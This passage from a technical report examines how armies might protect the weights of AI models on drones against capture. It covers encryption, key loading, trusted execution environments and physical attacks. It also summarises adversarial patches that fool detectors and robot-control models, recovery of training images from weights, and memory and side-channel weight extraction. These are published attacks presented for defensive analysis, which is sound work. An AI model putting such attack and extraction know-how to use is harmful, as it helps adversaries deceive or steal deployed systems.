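If he has no working drone, he must rely on transfer, and the results depend heavily on how closely the models are related. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a patch made on OpenVLA and tested in simulation on π0, a robot-control model of a different design. It reduced π0's success rate only from 92.0 to 86.0 per cent. When Han and colleagues tried the same method on π0-FAST, 26.0 per cent of tasks failed, against 20.8 per cent with a harmless patch. Newer methods transfer better. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 63.68 per cent across 12 models, more than 42 percentage points above the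 best earlier methods.

Black-box methods have caught up with white-box ones in aerial detection too. *ColorFD* (2026) presents a black-box attack that equalled or beat leading white-box attacks on three detectors for satellite and aerial images. Its physical test was small, using coloured paper and four metal model aircraft. These results mean that keeping weights secret protects a model less than older comparisons suggested. Captured weights are still useful to an attacker, who can use them to run the model himself and try any black-box method on it.

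In the example fleet, a patch that fools the captured drone should also fool the other 199, at least until the army replaces the model.

### Traces of the training data

An army may want to hide where the images used to train its models were collected, and with what sensor. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit those images, which leaves traces of them in the weights, even though the weights do not contain the images as files.

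In 2022 Niv Haim and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel recovered training images from weights alone. They had trained small, simple networks on 500 pictures to tell vehicles from animals. Earlier mathematical work had proved that long training pushes the weights of such networks, apart from their overall scale, towards a sum over the training examples:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

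Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for the i-th training image and yᵢ for its label, +1 or −1. Φ is the network's output, ∇Φ is the direction to move the weights to raise that output, and λᵢ is how much the i-th image counts. The researchers knew θ, so they searched for images that would make the equation hold, and found recognisable versions of some of the training images.

Wang and colleagues retrained their detectors on similar numbers of images, 780 for the side street and fewer than 541 for the car park. But YOLOv3 has a more complicated design and had already been trained on another set of aerial images. The 2022 result shows that training images can be recovered from weights, but it doesn't show that a captor could recover them from a drone's detector.

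The improvement from retraining is a cruder trace that would be easier to find. Retraining raised confidence from 0.83 to 0.96 on side-street images that Wang and colleagues had kept out of training, and from 0.78 to 0.94 on the car park. A captor who also had the pre-trained model could run both models on photographs of his own positions and note where the captured one did better. That might tell him which sites or vehicles the enemy had photographed. Wang and colleagues did not test this use, and an improvement might only mean that the training images were taken from a similar angle.

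Some training data contains no such secrets. According to DroneXL, Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute said the Molniya weapon was trained in simulation. If so, even a perfect reconstruction of its training data would produce computer graphics of petrol stations instead of reconnaissance photographs.

### Clues to tactics

A captor can learn what a drone will attack from its list of target categories. With the weights, he can also measure how well it recognises each target. He can run pictures of a fuel truck through the model at different distances, in rain or under camouflage netting, and record the confidence. If the code requires a confidence of 0.50 before an attack and one kind of net lowers the truck's score to 0.45, he knows which net to issue. Removing the category names from the code would not stop him, because he could run pictures of known objects through the model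 and see which output rises.

The owner needs the same information. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told The New York Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to fix them. With a copy of the weights, Ukrainian engineers could look for those mistakes without waiting for the next attack.

Capturing one weapon may also reveal something about others. Militarnyi lists the same computer, the Jetson Orin, in the Molniya, the V2U attack drone, a version of the Shahed and the S-71M missile. These weapons don't necessarily have the same weights, but some of their models may be related. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote in July that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network.

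Analysts cannot learn from code or weights why the enemy made its choices. The air defence officials who listed the targets of the Molniya tests also said they did not know why Russia had chosen them.

### A key and a set of weights compared

The table compares a cipher key with the weights of a model on a drone.

| | Cipher key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 128 or 256 bits | 5 megabytes for a very small detector, 1.5 gigabytes in the example fleet |
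| Cost of replacement | Almost nothing to generate, plus distribution | New training, testing and distribution, and often new labelled images |
| Time to replace | As long as it takes to reach every holder; many armies did it daily | As long as it takes to train, test and reload every drone |
| Shared across the fleet | Only within a radio net, or not at all | Normally identical on every drone |
| Value on its own | None without the messages or signals it protects | A working model for anyone with a suitable computer |
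| What a leak exposes | Traffic under that key, including recordings | The model's abilities and weaknesses on every drone that carries it, and possibly its training data |

The size of model weights is no longer much of an obstacle to copying them, but even a 5-megabyte file is far too large to memorise or to issue on a punched card, as armies did with keys.

How hard a captured model is to replace varies more than the table suggests. An army that retrains a public detector on several hundred images, as Wang and colleagues did, spends most of its effort on labelling and testing. If it has trained a large model on data that took years to gather, losing the weights is more like losing the design of a weapon. In either case, the army cannot make the captured copy useless by generating a new random number.

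### The code dictionary

Model weights are both the apparatus and the secret, the same defect for which Kerckhoffs condemned the code dictionary. Each copy in the field therefore adds to the risk, and after a loss the army has to replace the weights, not just a key.

An enemy who captures a codebook, however, can read messages, including any he recorded before the capture. Captured weights don't reveal orders or reports, but the enemy can use them to predict how the remaining drones will behave for as long as the army keeps flying the same model.

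A captured codebook also works immediately and every time, because anyone who looks up 4127 finds the word it stands for. To use captured weights, an enemy must first design a patch, print it and fix it to every vehicle he wants to hide, and the patch will sometimes fail. In the ARMOR experiments with the drone, the best patch lowered an ordinary detector's average confidence to 0.43, and many cars would still have been above the detection threshold.

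In another respect, losing weights is worse than losing a codebook, because the enemy can keep running them, and retrain them for his own drones, after their owner has withdrawn the model. A stolen codebook lets him read its owner's messages and perhaps forge some, but it gives him no new ability once the owner stops using it.

In how they should be issued, reported lost and replaced, weights are therefore much more like a code dictionary than a cipher machine. An army that treats them like a machine because they are bulky and installed in the hardware would be relying on a separate secret key, which weights do not have.

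### When captured weights reveal little

The weights may often not be worth keeping secret, though the argument so far assumes they are. RAND excluded public models from its study because securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Many military models could closely resemble public ones. If an army retrains a public detector on a few hundred images, the enemy already has the architecture and a good approximation of the weights. The ARMOR results give a rough measure of how useful that approximation is, since the pre-trained model was enough for about three-quarters of the patch's effect.

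The enemy lacks the changes that retraining made to the public model. These changes may be small and still contain the facts an army most wants to hide, such as which vehicles the model can recognise and how well it does so from a particular height. Ukraine could not have learned from the public parent of a propane-tank detector that anyone was targeting propane tanks. But the Molniya's code also contained this information, so protecting the weights alone would not have kept it secret.

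Models also go out of date. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that operators of AI-equipped drones still have to modify and retrain the models for new or complex environments. A model trained on summer fields may be of little use in snow, even to a captor. This helps the owner only if the model goes out of date before the enemy can recover a drone and act on what he finds. In the example fleet, the enemy would usually have a copy of a new model on the day the army first flew it. He might then design a patch in minutes or hours, although fitting it to his vehicles would take longer.

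An army can measure much of this before it fields a model. Its testers can design patches using only the public parent model, then using queries to a working drone, and finally using the full weights. They can then compare how many vehicles each patch hides. If the last patch hides few more vehicles than the first, keeping the weights secret does little to protect the fleet from deception. The test would not measure how useful a working copy or the training data might be to the enemy.

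## Encrypting stored weights and loading the key before a mission

If an army's tests show that secret weights protect its drones, it can start by encrypting the file that holds the weights. This treats the weights as a message, with a short key that the army can keep apart from the drone and change at will, as Kerckhoffs required. The makers of the Molniya had not encrypted their weights. Laptops and phones routinely encrypt their storage, and a good cipher protects a file of weights as well as it protects radio traffic. But the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the cipher no longer protects them once they are decrypted.

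### Two levels of encryption

Designers usually encrypt in two levels. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays off the platform, encrypts the data key. For the example fleet of 200 drones, each with the same 1.5 gigabytes of weights, the procedure would run as follows.

1. At a secure site, the army generates a random 256-bit data key D and encrypts the weights W with it, which gives the file C = E(D, W).
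2. It generates a second key Kᵢ for each drone i and encrypts the data key under it, which gives a wrapped key Bᵢ = E(Kᵢ, D).
3. It copies C and Bᵢ onto drone i and sends Kᵢ to the launch site separately, in a fill device. C is the same on every drone, but Bᵢ is not.
4. Before launch, the ground station authenticates the drone. It sends a random number, and a security chip on the drone signs this number together with a digital fingerprint of the software that is running. The chip signs with a private key that never leaves it. The station checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version.
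5. The station sends Kᵢ, encrypted so that only that chip can read it.
6. The chip uses Kᵢ to recover D, and the computer uses D to decrypt the weights into volatile memory, which loses its contents without power.
7. The drone erases both keys, at the latest when it lands, loses power or detects tampering. On the same signals it overwrites the weights in memory.

Without authentication, the enemy could present a captured drone, or a laptop imitating one, and receive a key. The fingerprint guards against altered drone software that saves the decrypted weights to an ordinary file.

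The second level saves a lot of copying. To change the second key on every drone, the army replaces 200 wrapped keys of about 40 bytes each, or 8 kilobytes in all, instead of loading 300 gigabytes of newly encrypted weights. But once the data key D has leaked, changing the second keys does nothing, because D decrypts every copy of C that the enemy has collected. Changing D would not help either, since the enemy already has the weights. Rekeying a radio network protects future messages because they are new, but the drones would still be using the same weights.

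The example drone can decrypt its weights once before launch, which takes three seconds at 500 megabytes a second. *In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss* (2025) reports that a separate circuit for AES, the standard modern cipher, adds significant delay, chip area and energy use on small devices. This overhead matters for very small chips and for designs that decrypt continuously, but much less for a reconnaissance drone whose computer can run a 3-billion-weight model.

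Ordinary software can undo the protection by accident. Programs that run models often convert the weights to suit the chip and save the converted copy so that the next start is faster. Operating systems may also write parts of memory to storage when memory runs short or a program crashes. Any of these files could contain readable weights and would remain after the battery died. The designer has to switch these features off or encrypt what they write.

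### What a captor gets in each state

The table covers one drone from the depot to a crash. In this example, the drone erases its keys as soon as the weights are in memory and keeps no key for restarting.

| State | Where the second key is | Where readable weights are | What a captor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| In storage | In a secure key store elsewhere | Nowhere on the drone | An encrypted file |
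| In transit to the launch site | In a fill device that travels separately | Nowhere on the drone | An encrypted file, or the weights if he also takes the fill device and gets the security chip to accept the key |
| Armed on the ground | With the ground crew, and for a few seconds in the drone's security chip | In memory | A working model, and the weights if he can read the memory |
| In flight | With the ground crew | In memory | Nothing until the drone comes down |
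| Downed with power | With the ground crew | In memory, unless a sensor has triggered erasure | A working model and possibly the weights, or an encrypted file if erasure worked |
| Downed without power | With the ground crew | Nowhere, once the memory has faded | An encrypted file |

Encryption fully protects the weights against theft from a depot or an ambush on the road, provided the fill device travels by another route. However, armies lose most drones in flight, and what the enemy can then recover depends largely on whether the battery is still connected. A drone that burns on impact leaves nothing to recover, but if jamming forces it into a soft landing, its computer may still be running with the weights in memory.

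Weights can be easy to extract from a running computer. *Tessera* (2026) reports recovering all the weights of three models from the memory of an Nvidia Jetson, a relative of the module in the Molniya, without exploiting any flaw. According to *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), someone with full control of a phone can intercept an encrypted model as it loads.

Protection therefore depends on erasing the memory in the minutes after a crash. Even at 10 gigabytes a second, a computer overwrites 1.5 gigabytes in 0.15 seconds. Ordinary memory chips also lose their contents within seconds or minutes of losing power, though more slowly when cold. Deciding what should trigger the erasure is harder. A sensor that reacts to every hard jolt will sometimes blind a healthy drone in mid-flight, while one that reacts only to violent impacts will miss a soft landing. A reconnaissance drone can at least treat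 any landing away from its launch site as a capture, but only if it knows where it is, and it may not know under jamming.

### Restarting without a radio link

Keeping the key off the drone works as long as the drone's computer never needs it again. If the voltage dips or the software crashes in flight, the computer restarts with empty memory and cannot decrypt the model file. It then needs a key stored on board, a key from someone else, or a way to finish the flight without the model.

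To illustrate the drawbacks with invented figures, suppose that the computer restarts on 3 per cent of flights and that, independently of the restarts, jamming blocks the radio for the whole flight on 60 per cent.

| Design | Flights on which the drone loses its model |
|---|---|
| Key stored on the drone | None |
| No key after launch | 3 per cent |
| Key requested by radio after a restart | 1.8 per cent |
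| Model erased whenever the drone loses contact | At least 60 per cent |

Requesting a key by radio saves fewer than half of the affected flights, because jamming is common where drones are most useful. Erasing the weights on lost contact is far worse, since a jammer would disable most of the fleet. Vendors do propose it, and Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026) advertises a design in which drones neutralise their data as soon as they lose contact or detect tampering. The paper's summary does not discuss jamming. An army would have to delay erasure for at least as long as the longest jamming it expects, and a downed drone would keep its weights during that time.

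For short flights, the simplest option is probably to load the key before launch and accept the 3 per cent. A drone without its model may still be able to fly home on autopilot.

Loading the key before a mission is harder on platforms that have to wait. A ground vehicle may switch its computer off for days to save its battery, an underwater vehicle is out of reach of ordinary radio, and the crew of a missile battery may have no time to load keys when an attack begins. Each must either keep its memory powered for the whole wait, with readable weights in it, or store its own key. In this they are like Boak's satellites, except that an enemy can reach a parked vehicle.

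A key stored on a drone may prevent a captor from copying the weights, but it does not prevent him from running the model. If the drone can start its model without help, it can still do so after capture. The captor fits a charged battery, and the security chip releases the key as designed. He can then experiment on the working model, which the tests of adversarial patches showed is often enough to find a way to deceive it.

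Makers of commercial systems accept this weakness because they are mainly trying to stop customers from making unlicensed copies. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes that a company selling a model first check the customer's security chip, then send a decryption key that only that chip can open, so the encrypted file is useless if copied to another computer. *Security and Real-time FPGA integration for Learned Image Compression* (2025) describes a similar system on an embedded board, which encrypts its weights with a 256-bit key, exchanges that key using the device's own key pair, and then stores it on the device. Both schemes stop a customer with one licence from running extra copies, but neither protects the model from someone who captures the licensed device, since that device can already run it.

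A designer can compromise by keeping the key in a small battery-powered chip set to erase it after, say, ten minutes without a signal from the flight computer. The key then survives a voltage dip but is gone from a wreck found an hour later. An enemy who arrives within ten minutes, or who keeps the computer running, can still use the key.

### Keys that expire, tokens and split keys

The ten-minute chip uses one kind of time-limited key. GPS keys also expire, and a captured receiver becomes nearly useless when they do, because the satellites have started using new ones. An encrypted file on a captured drone doesn't change, so the key that opens it today will still open it in ten years. An expiry date on a weight key is therefore only an instruction to the chip to stop using the key, and it works as long as the chip keeps accurate time and resists tampering. If the chip takes the time from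 GPS, an enemy may be able to broadcast a false date. If it has its own clock, the enemy can try to slow or stop it. An enemy who extracts the key can keep using it after the expiry date.

An operator's token needs neither a clock nor a radio link, so jamming can't stop it from working. The operator plugs it in before launch, waits for the weights to load, and removes it, much as users of American cipher machines did with the crypto ignition key. The drone leaves without the token, so it cannot restart its model in flight. The token stays with the crew, who may be only a few kilometres from the front. If one token serves 20 drones, capturing it along with any of those drones may expose the weights. If each drone has its own token, the crew has to carry 20 tokens and match each to its drone, and may keep spares to hand, as VINSON's users did with their fill devices.

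Splitting a key between platforms lets a drone restart without contacting its base. In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret into shares so that any set of a chosen size can recover it, while a smaller set reveals nothing about it. To let any two drones recover the key, the designer picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and gives each drone a different point on the line.

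Suppose the secret is 7, the line is 7 + 4x, and the arithmetic starts again from 0 after 10. Drone 1 gets 7 + 4 = 11, which counts as 0. Drone 2 gets 4 and drone 3 gets 8. If drone 1 restarts, it obtains the 8 from drone 3 over a short-range link. The line rises by 8 in the two steps from drone 1 to drone 3, or 4 per step, so its value one step before drone 1, at x = 0, is 0 − 4, which counts as 7. A captor with only drone 1 knows that the line's value is 0 at x = 1, but for every possible secret from 0 to 10 there is a line with that value. Real systems use numbers as long as the key.

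With the 1 per cent daily risk assumed earlier, the chance that at least two drones in a group of 20 come down in recoverable condition on the same day is about 1.7 per cent, against 18 per cent for at least one. If the shares stay the same for 30 days, the chance of losing at least two drones in that time rises to about 98 per cent. The army would therefore have to issue new shares every day and make sure that old shares cannot be combined with new ones. The drones must also ignore a captured drone that someone has switched back on, for example by not answering any drone that has missed several position reports. A drone that comes down alone and still running exposes its weights whatever its neighbours do, because the readable copy is already in its memory.

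Two executives of the consulting firm Booz Allen have suggested splitting the software instead of the key. *Protecting Classified Algorithms in Unmanned Systems in the Pacific*, their sponsored article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, proposes that each vehicle carry only some of the algorithms for a task, such as analysing radar data, and send its results to a central location. A captor would then get only some of the algorithms, even from a running vehicle, and splitting the key cannot offer that protection. But the vehicles would need the radio for every analysis, while drones with a split key need it only after a restart.

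### One model behind 200 keys

Giving each drone its own key limits the damage from a captured drone very effectively for communications, but much less for model weights. All 200 encrypted files contain the same model, so the captor needs to decrypt only one.

Suppose that each captured drone yields its weights with probability p, independently of the others, perhaps because the crash sensor failed and the battery held. The chance that none of n captured drones yields them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

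1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2 per cent and n = 120, this is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91 per cent. These and the other figures in the table are illustrative, because no public record shows how often anyone recovers the weights from a captured drone.

| Chance that one captured drone yields its weights | After 10 captures | After 50 | After 120 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1% | 5% | 11% | 39% |
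| 0.5 per cent | 5% | 22% | 45% | 92% |
| 2 per cent | 18% | 64% | 91% | over 99.9% |

At two losses a day, the example fleet would lose 120 drones in about two months if the army replaced each one. Protection that works 98 times out of 100 would more likely than not have failed at least once by the 35th capture, in the third week. To keep the risk of any failure below 10 per cent over 120 captures, the army would have to keep p, the chance of failure per capture, below about 0.09 per cent, or fewer than one failure per 1,100 captures.

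Radio keys with the same 2 per cent failure rate would cause far less trouble. After 120 captures the enemy would have the keys of 2.4 drones on average, and the controller would already have replaced most of those keys.

The assumption of independence suits accidents, such as a sensor that sticks or a battery that survives the impact, but not a flaw in the design. If the 2 per cent is the chance that the security chip has a flaw that enemy engineers can exploit on every drone, the chance of exposure is 2 per cent after the first capture and still 2 per cent after the 120th. A real fleet has both kinds of risk. The army could estimate how often accidents happen by testing erasure on many drones, but it would learn little about undiscovered flaws. And if the enemy finds a way to extract keys stored on the drones, they can use it on every wreck they have kept.

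Separate keys are still worth having. If the whole fleet shared one second key, a stolen fill device could open every encrypted file the enemy had collected, rather than only the files from drones whose keys it holds. Separate keys also let the army withhold the key from a drone that has gone missing and reappeared. The provider of the image-compression system also marks the weights slightly differently for each customer before encrypting them. An army that marked each drone's weights in this way could tell which drone a leaked copy came from, although by then the enemy would have the model.

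### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice on encrypting weights concerns servers. NSA wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with other American agencies and with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys, for decryption on demand. For archived models, it advises storing the keys separately from the encrypted copies. It also recommends that organisations plan to delete keys irretrievably once a process that exposes a model has finished.

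These measures are close to the two-level design, but the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that run AI on their own premises or in a private cloud. Such organisations can keep the security module in a locked room near the server. If a drone carries the module on board, an enemy who captures the drone gets both the module and the encrypted file.

Later NSA guidance goes further and recommends encrypting AI data in storage, in transit and during computation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Encrypting the stored file protects the data only in storage.

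Guidance on drones covers capture but contains little about models. *Unmanned systems vulnerable to the enemy*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, refers designers to CNSSP-28, the American policy on the cybersecurity of unmanned national security systems. That policy requires encryption on all command and control links. According to the article, designers must also allow for an attacker with physical access and protect stored data with adequate cryptography.

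The rules for small army drones are looser. Under the U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026), drones of up to 55 pounds need no security authorisation if they and their controllers stay off the military network. Colonels and officers of equivalent rank, who may buy such drones, must ensure that the data the drones use, store or transmit is protected. The memo does not specify an encryption method or mention AI models, and it excludes drones that collect intelligence. In it, the Army's chief information officer states that buying networked drones quickly and in large numbers will require the Army to accept more cybersecurity risk. Accepting that risk is defensible for cheap drones with nearly public models but less so for a drone with weights trained on classified images, and the memo does not distinguish between them.

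Civilian agencies have more specific instructions from OMB, the White House budget office. *Ensuring Government Use of Secure Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) tells them to encrypt stored mission data "to the extent practicable" and to use validated cryptographic modules for sensitive data. They should consider drones that an operator can lock or wipe remotely, ideally without the manufacturer's help. After each mission, operators must also erase any sensitive information the drone collected. This last rule does not cover the model's weights, because they were installed on the drone, not collected by it. An agency head can exempt a purchase for up to three years if no drone meets both the security rules and the needs of the mission.

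Finding a suitable encryptor is another obstacle for small drones that carry classified models. The first NSA-certified encryptor for stored data up to Top Secret on unmanned systems dates from 2020, according to Inknowvation, a website that reproduces summaries of American research awards to small companies. Toyon, a company seeking to build a smaller one, said the available devices suited large unmanned systems but were too big, heavy and power-hungry for small vehicles.

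Other firms are working on the same problem. In a summary on Inknowvation, Arkham Technology describes an encryptor that can receive authenticated keys remotely. It is designed for the US Navy's unattended vehicles, including small aircraft. Remote loading would suit a vehicle that waits for weeks, as long as the key can reach it. Another Inknowvation summary describes a planned AI processor for small, expendable systems. It would be built around a commercial AI chip and include encryption for data classified up to Secret.

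## Protecting weights while the model runs

Encrypting the stored file protects the weights only until the drone decrypts them, which it must do before it can recognise anything. Some engineers have tried to keep the readable copy so small, and so deep inside the chip, that a captor cannot copy it even from a running drone. Most of their designs store a key on the drone, so they lose the protection a captured cipher machine has when its key is kept separately.

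### From flash memory to the accelerator

An ordinary cipher destroys the numerical meaning of a weight. Suppose a computer stores a weight of 5 as the bits 0101 and encrypts it by combining it with the key bits 0110, as in the crypto ignition key. The result is 0011, or 3. Multiplying a pixel brightness of 2 by the original weight gives 10, but multiplying it by the encrypted weight gives 6. Some special ciphers allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but they are far slower. With an ordinary cipher, the weights have to be readable wherever the multiplication happens.

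On the example drone, the 1.5 gigabytes of weights are stored as an encrypted file in flash storage. At start-up, the main processor decrypts them into main memory. The accelerator, the part of the chip that does the multiplications, then fetches them in small pieces into its own memory. *Tessera* lists 4 megabytes of this memory for the accelerators of two Nvidia Jetson boards. The example model is 375 times as large, so the accelerator would have to fetch the weights again for every image. At ten images a second, 15 gigabytes of weights would cross the wires between memory and chip each second.

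On a Jetson, the main processor and the accelerator share one main memory, so a program with administrator rights can read the weights on their way to the accelerator. Animan Naskar's *Tessera* demonstrates this on a Jetson AGX Xavier with two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and a small language model, DistilBERT-Tiny. The recovered weights of all three matched the originals byte for byte, and the attack required no equipment beyond the board.

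The experiment began with administrator rights, which the captor of a well-configured drone would first have to obtain. Getting them can be cheap. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* describes how three doctoral students bought a Tesla circuit board from a scrap dealer and broke into it with tools worth a few hundred euros.

### Decrypting next to the accelerator

Naskar's proposed defence moves decryption to the last possible point before the multiplication. It would work as follows.

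1. The manufacturer generates a pair of keys for each chip. It burns the private key into fuses on the chip, where only a small protected processor can read it, and puts the public key in a certificate.
2. The model's developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit model key. The developer then encrypts the model key under the chip's public key, together with a fingerprint of the approved application's signing certificate.
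3. When the application starts, the protected processor recovers the model key, checks the application against the fingerprint, and passes the key to a decryption circuit by a route that the main processor cannot read.
4. The circuit sits between main memory and the accelerator and decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time. The readable copy exists only in the accelerator's own memory, which the main processor cannot access.
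5. Before the accelerator switches to another task, hardware wipes that memory and the key.

Main memory would then contain only encrypted weights, so a captor would recover nothing useful by using the method that worked on the Xavier, chilling the memory chips to preserve their contents, or tapping the wires that lead to them.

To avoid slowing the model down, the circuit does most of its work before the data arrives. It encrypts the memory address P, together with a number n chosen for the model, to produce a string of bits called the keystream. It then combines the keystream with the encrypted weights C to get the readable weights M:

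M = C ⊕ AES(k, n ‖ ⌊P/64⌋)

Here k is the model key, ‖ joins two numbers end to end, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, as in the crypto ignition key. The formula must include the address because networks often contain long runs of zeros. If the circuit used the keystream 0110 everywhere, it would encrypt 0000 as 0110, and anyone who recognised the zeros could decrypt everything else.

AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte piece needs four differently numbered blocks. The formula provides only one number, so an engineer would have to extend it. The developer would also have to know in advance where in memory each drone will load its weights.

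Nobody has built the chip, so most of the performance figures come from calculation. Naskar measured how long existing processors take to produce 64 bytes of keystream and to fetch data from memory. The Xavier took 16.8 and 43.2 nanoseconds, and the newer AGX Orin took 12.1 and 38.7, so a decryption circuit should have the keystream ready before the weights arrive. *Tessera* projects from these measurements that the accelerator would get 98.5 per cent of its normal memory speed, against 72.0 per cent on the Xavier if decryption had to wait for the data. It also estimates that the circuit would occupy 0.04 square millimetres and draw 90 milliwatts. The speed projections are upper limits, because the calculation leaves out much of what slows real memory. The size and power estimates would have to be badly wrong to matter on a drone.

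The security analysis assumes that the enemy cannot get anything out of the chip itself. It excludes opening the chip, fault injection (disturbing the voltage or clock so that the chip skips a check), tampering by the manufacturer, and side channels (measuring the power the decryption circuit draws or the radio waves it emits). These exclusions are reasonable for a company worried about customers copying its software, but an enemy laboratory with many captured drones would start with the excluded attacks.

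The design also does not check whether the weights have been altered, a gap that *Tessera* calls its most urgent. Flipping an encrypted bit in memory flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. Naskar worries that an attacker could make the model misclassify objects, but a captor might also learn about the weights this way. In the four-pixel model used earlier, reversing the sign of the first weight moves the score from 0.4 to −0.4. This change of 0.8 equals twice the weight multiplied by the pixel's brightness of 0.5, so the weight must be 0.8. Recovering weights from a deep network would be much harder, but a captor has plenty of time.

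### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the version that data centres use, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the operating system never has. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the graphics processor (GPU) and to the link between the two chips. Before sending any secrets, the owner checks signed reports from both chips, a step called attestation. The hardware then protects the weights the whole time they are in use.

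Small devices have much less protected memory. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) uses TrustZone-M, a TEE for microcontrollers that divides the chip into a Secure World and a Normal World. The Secure World typically has tens of kilobytes of memory, around a hundredth of what even the 5-megabyte detector from the ARMOR experiments needs. *VECODI* therefore runs the model in Normal World memory and uses the Secure World to stop other software from reading the model. On a development board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to the running time.

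VECODI can also limit how many times the model runs, because encryption alone does not stop a captor from querying the model to design attacks against it. A one-hour reconnaissance flight at ten images a second needs 36,000 runs, so an army might authorise 40,000 before each launch. With only 12,800 queries, Han and colleagues still made a patch that caused about half of a robot's tasks to fail. A captor who brought the drone down soon after launch could therefore make a fairly good patch, while one who recovered it near the end of its flight would have only a few thousand queries left. The limit works only if the captor cannot reset the counter, and VECODI, like most work on TrustZone-M, leaves physical attacks out of its threat model.

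Nvidia's newer small boards, the Jetson Orin and Thor series, already encrypt data on its way to main memory by default and decrypt it on the way back, according to Nvidia's *Memory Encryption*. Orin boards have had the feature since January 2023. It protects against someone who taps the wires to memory, but the memory controller decrypts data for whichever part of the chip requests it, so encryption alone would not stop a program with administrator rights from reading the weights. The feature does not cover the Xavier, the board in Naskar's experiment.

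*Tessera* argues that memory encryption can multiply memory traffic by up to 32, because the chip has to decrypt a whole 4-kilobyte page to use 128 bytes of it. Nvidia states that its own memory encryption adds little delay and should not affect performance, so this objection does not seem to apply to the Orin. The better argument for Naskar's design is that it keeps readable weights away from the main processor.

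### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

Memory encryption on current servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result until the key changes. Someone who watches the wires cannot read the data directly, but can see when a value recurs and can sometimes identify it by comparing it with known values. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this by mixing in a number that changed with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, a third of what the example model needs.

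In 2025 researchers published three attacks that exploit this weakness with an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a processor and its memory. KU Leuven announced one, Battering RAM, which its researchers worked on with the University of Birmingham. The Hacker News (2025) reported on another, WireTap. The WireTap researchers then extended their method to newer memory with a third attack, TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues summarise in *Poster: TEE.fail* (2026). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips that needs no interposer.

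| Attack | Access | Equipment cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Protected data from Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | The server's memory slots | About $1,000 | The key with which an Intel TEE proves that it is genuine |
| TEE.fail | The memory slots, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | The same kind of key from a fully updated newer Intel server, and a program's signing keys from an AMD one |
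| EPYC Milan attack | Software only | None | The secret seed from which the chip derives the key that proves its identity |

With the key from TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues could also run programs on an unprotected GPU while passing Nvidia's attestation. A laptop with a drone's stolen attestation key could similarly pass the ground station's check and receive the decryption key. The army could limit the damage by refusing decryption keys to missing drones, but it could not stop a captor from reading the weights from the memory of a drone he already holds.

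The three interposer attacks targeted servers, whose memory modules plug into slots. A Jetson's memory chips are soldered in place, which makes an interposer harder to fit. But the Orin uses AES-XTS, the encryption mode that *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies as one source of the weakness in servers, so a captor with good soldering equipment has a reason to try the attack.

The manufacturers do not promise that their processors will resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Some users of server TEEs now verify that a machine is in a guarded data centre before trusting it,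 which an army cannot do for a drone over enemy territory.

### Power and radio emissions

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary with the numbers it is processing. An attacker can record both while the model runs, calculate how they would vary for different guesses at a weight, and see which guess best fits the recordings. This takes many recordings, called traces, because the variations are faint.

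Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, could easily distinguish 15 well-known architectures using the emissions of a Jetson Nano. That matters little if the architecture is already public. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered individual weights from the first two layers of an image classifier on a Jetson Nano and a Jetson Orin Nano. They removed the cooling and placed a probe beside the chip, and they needed a laboratory oscilloscope, a second board to practise on and knowledge of the architecture. Recording took ten days on the Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. Aligning the traces took another day or two.

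After that, each weight took about five or six minutes to compute. At five minutes each, a detector with 3 million weights would take about 28 years on one machine, or three and a half months on a hundred. The example drone's 3 billion weights would take a hundred machines about 285 years.

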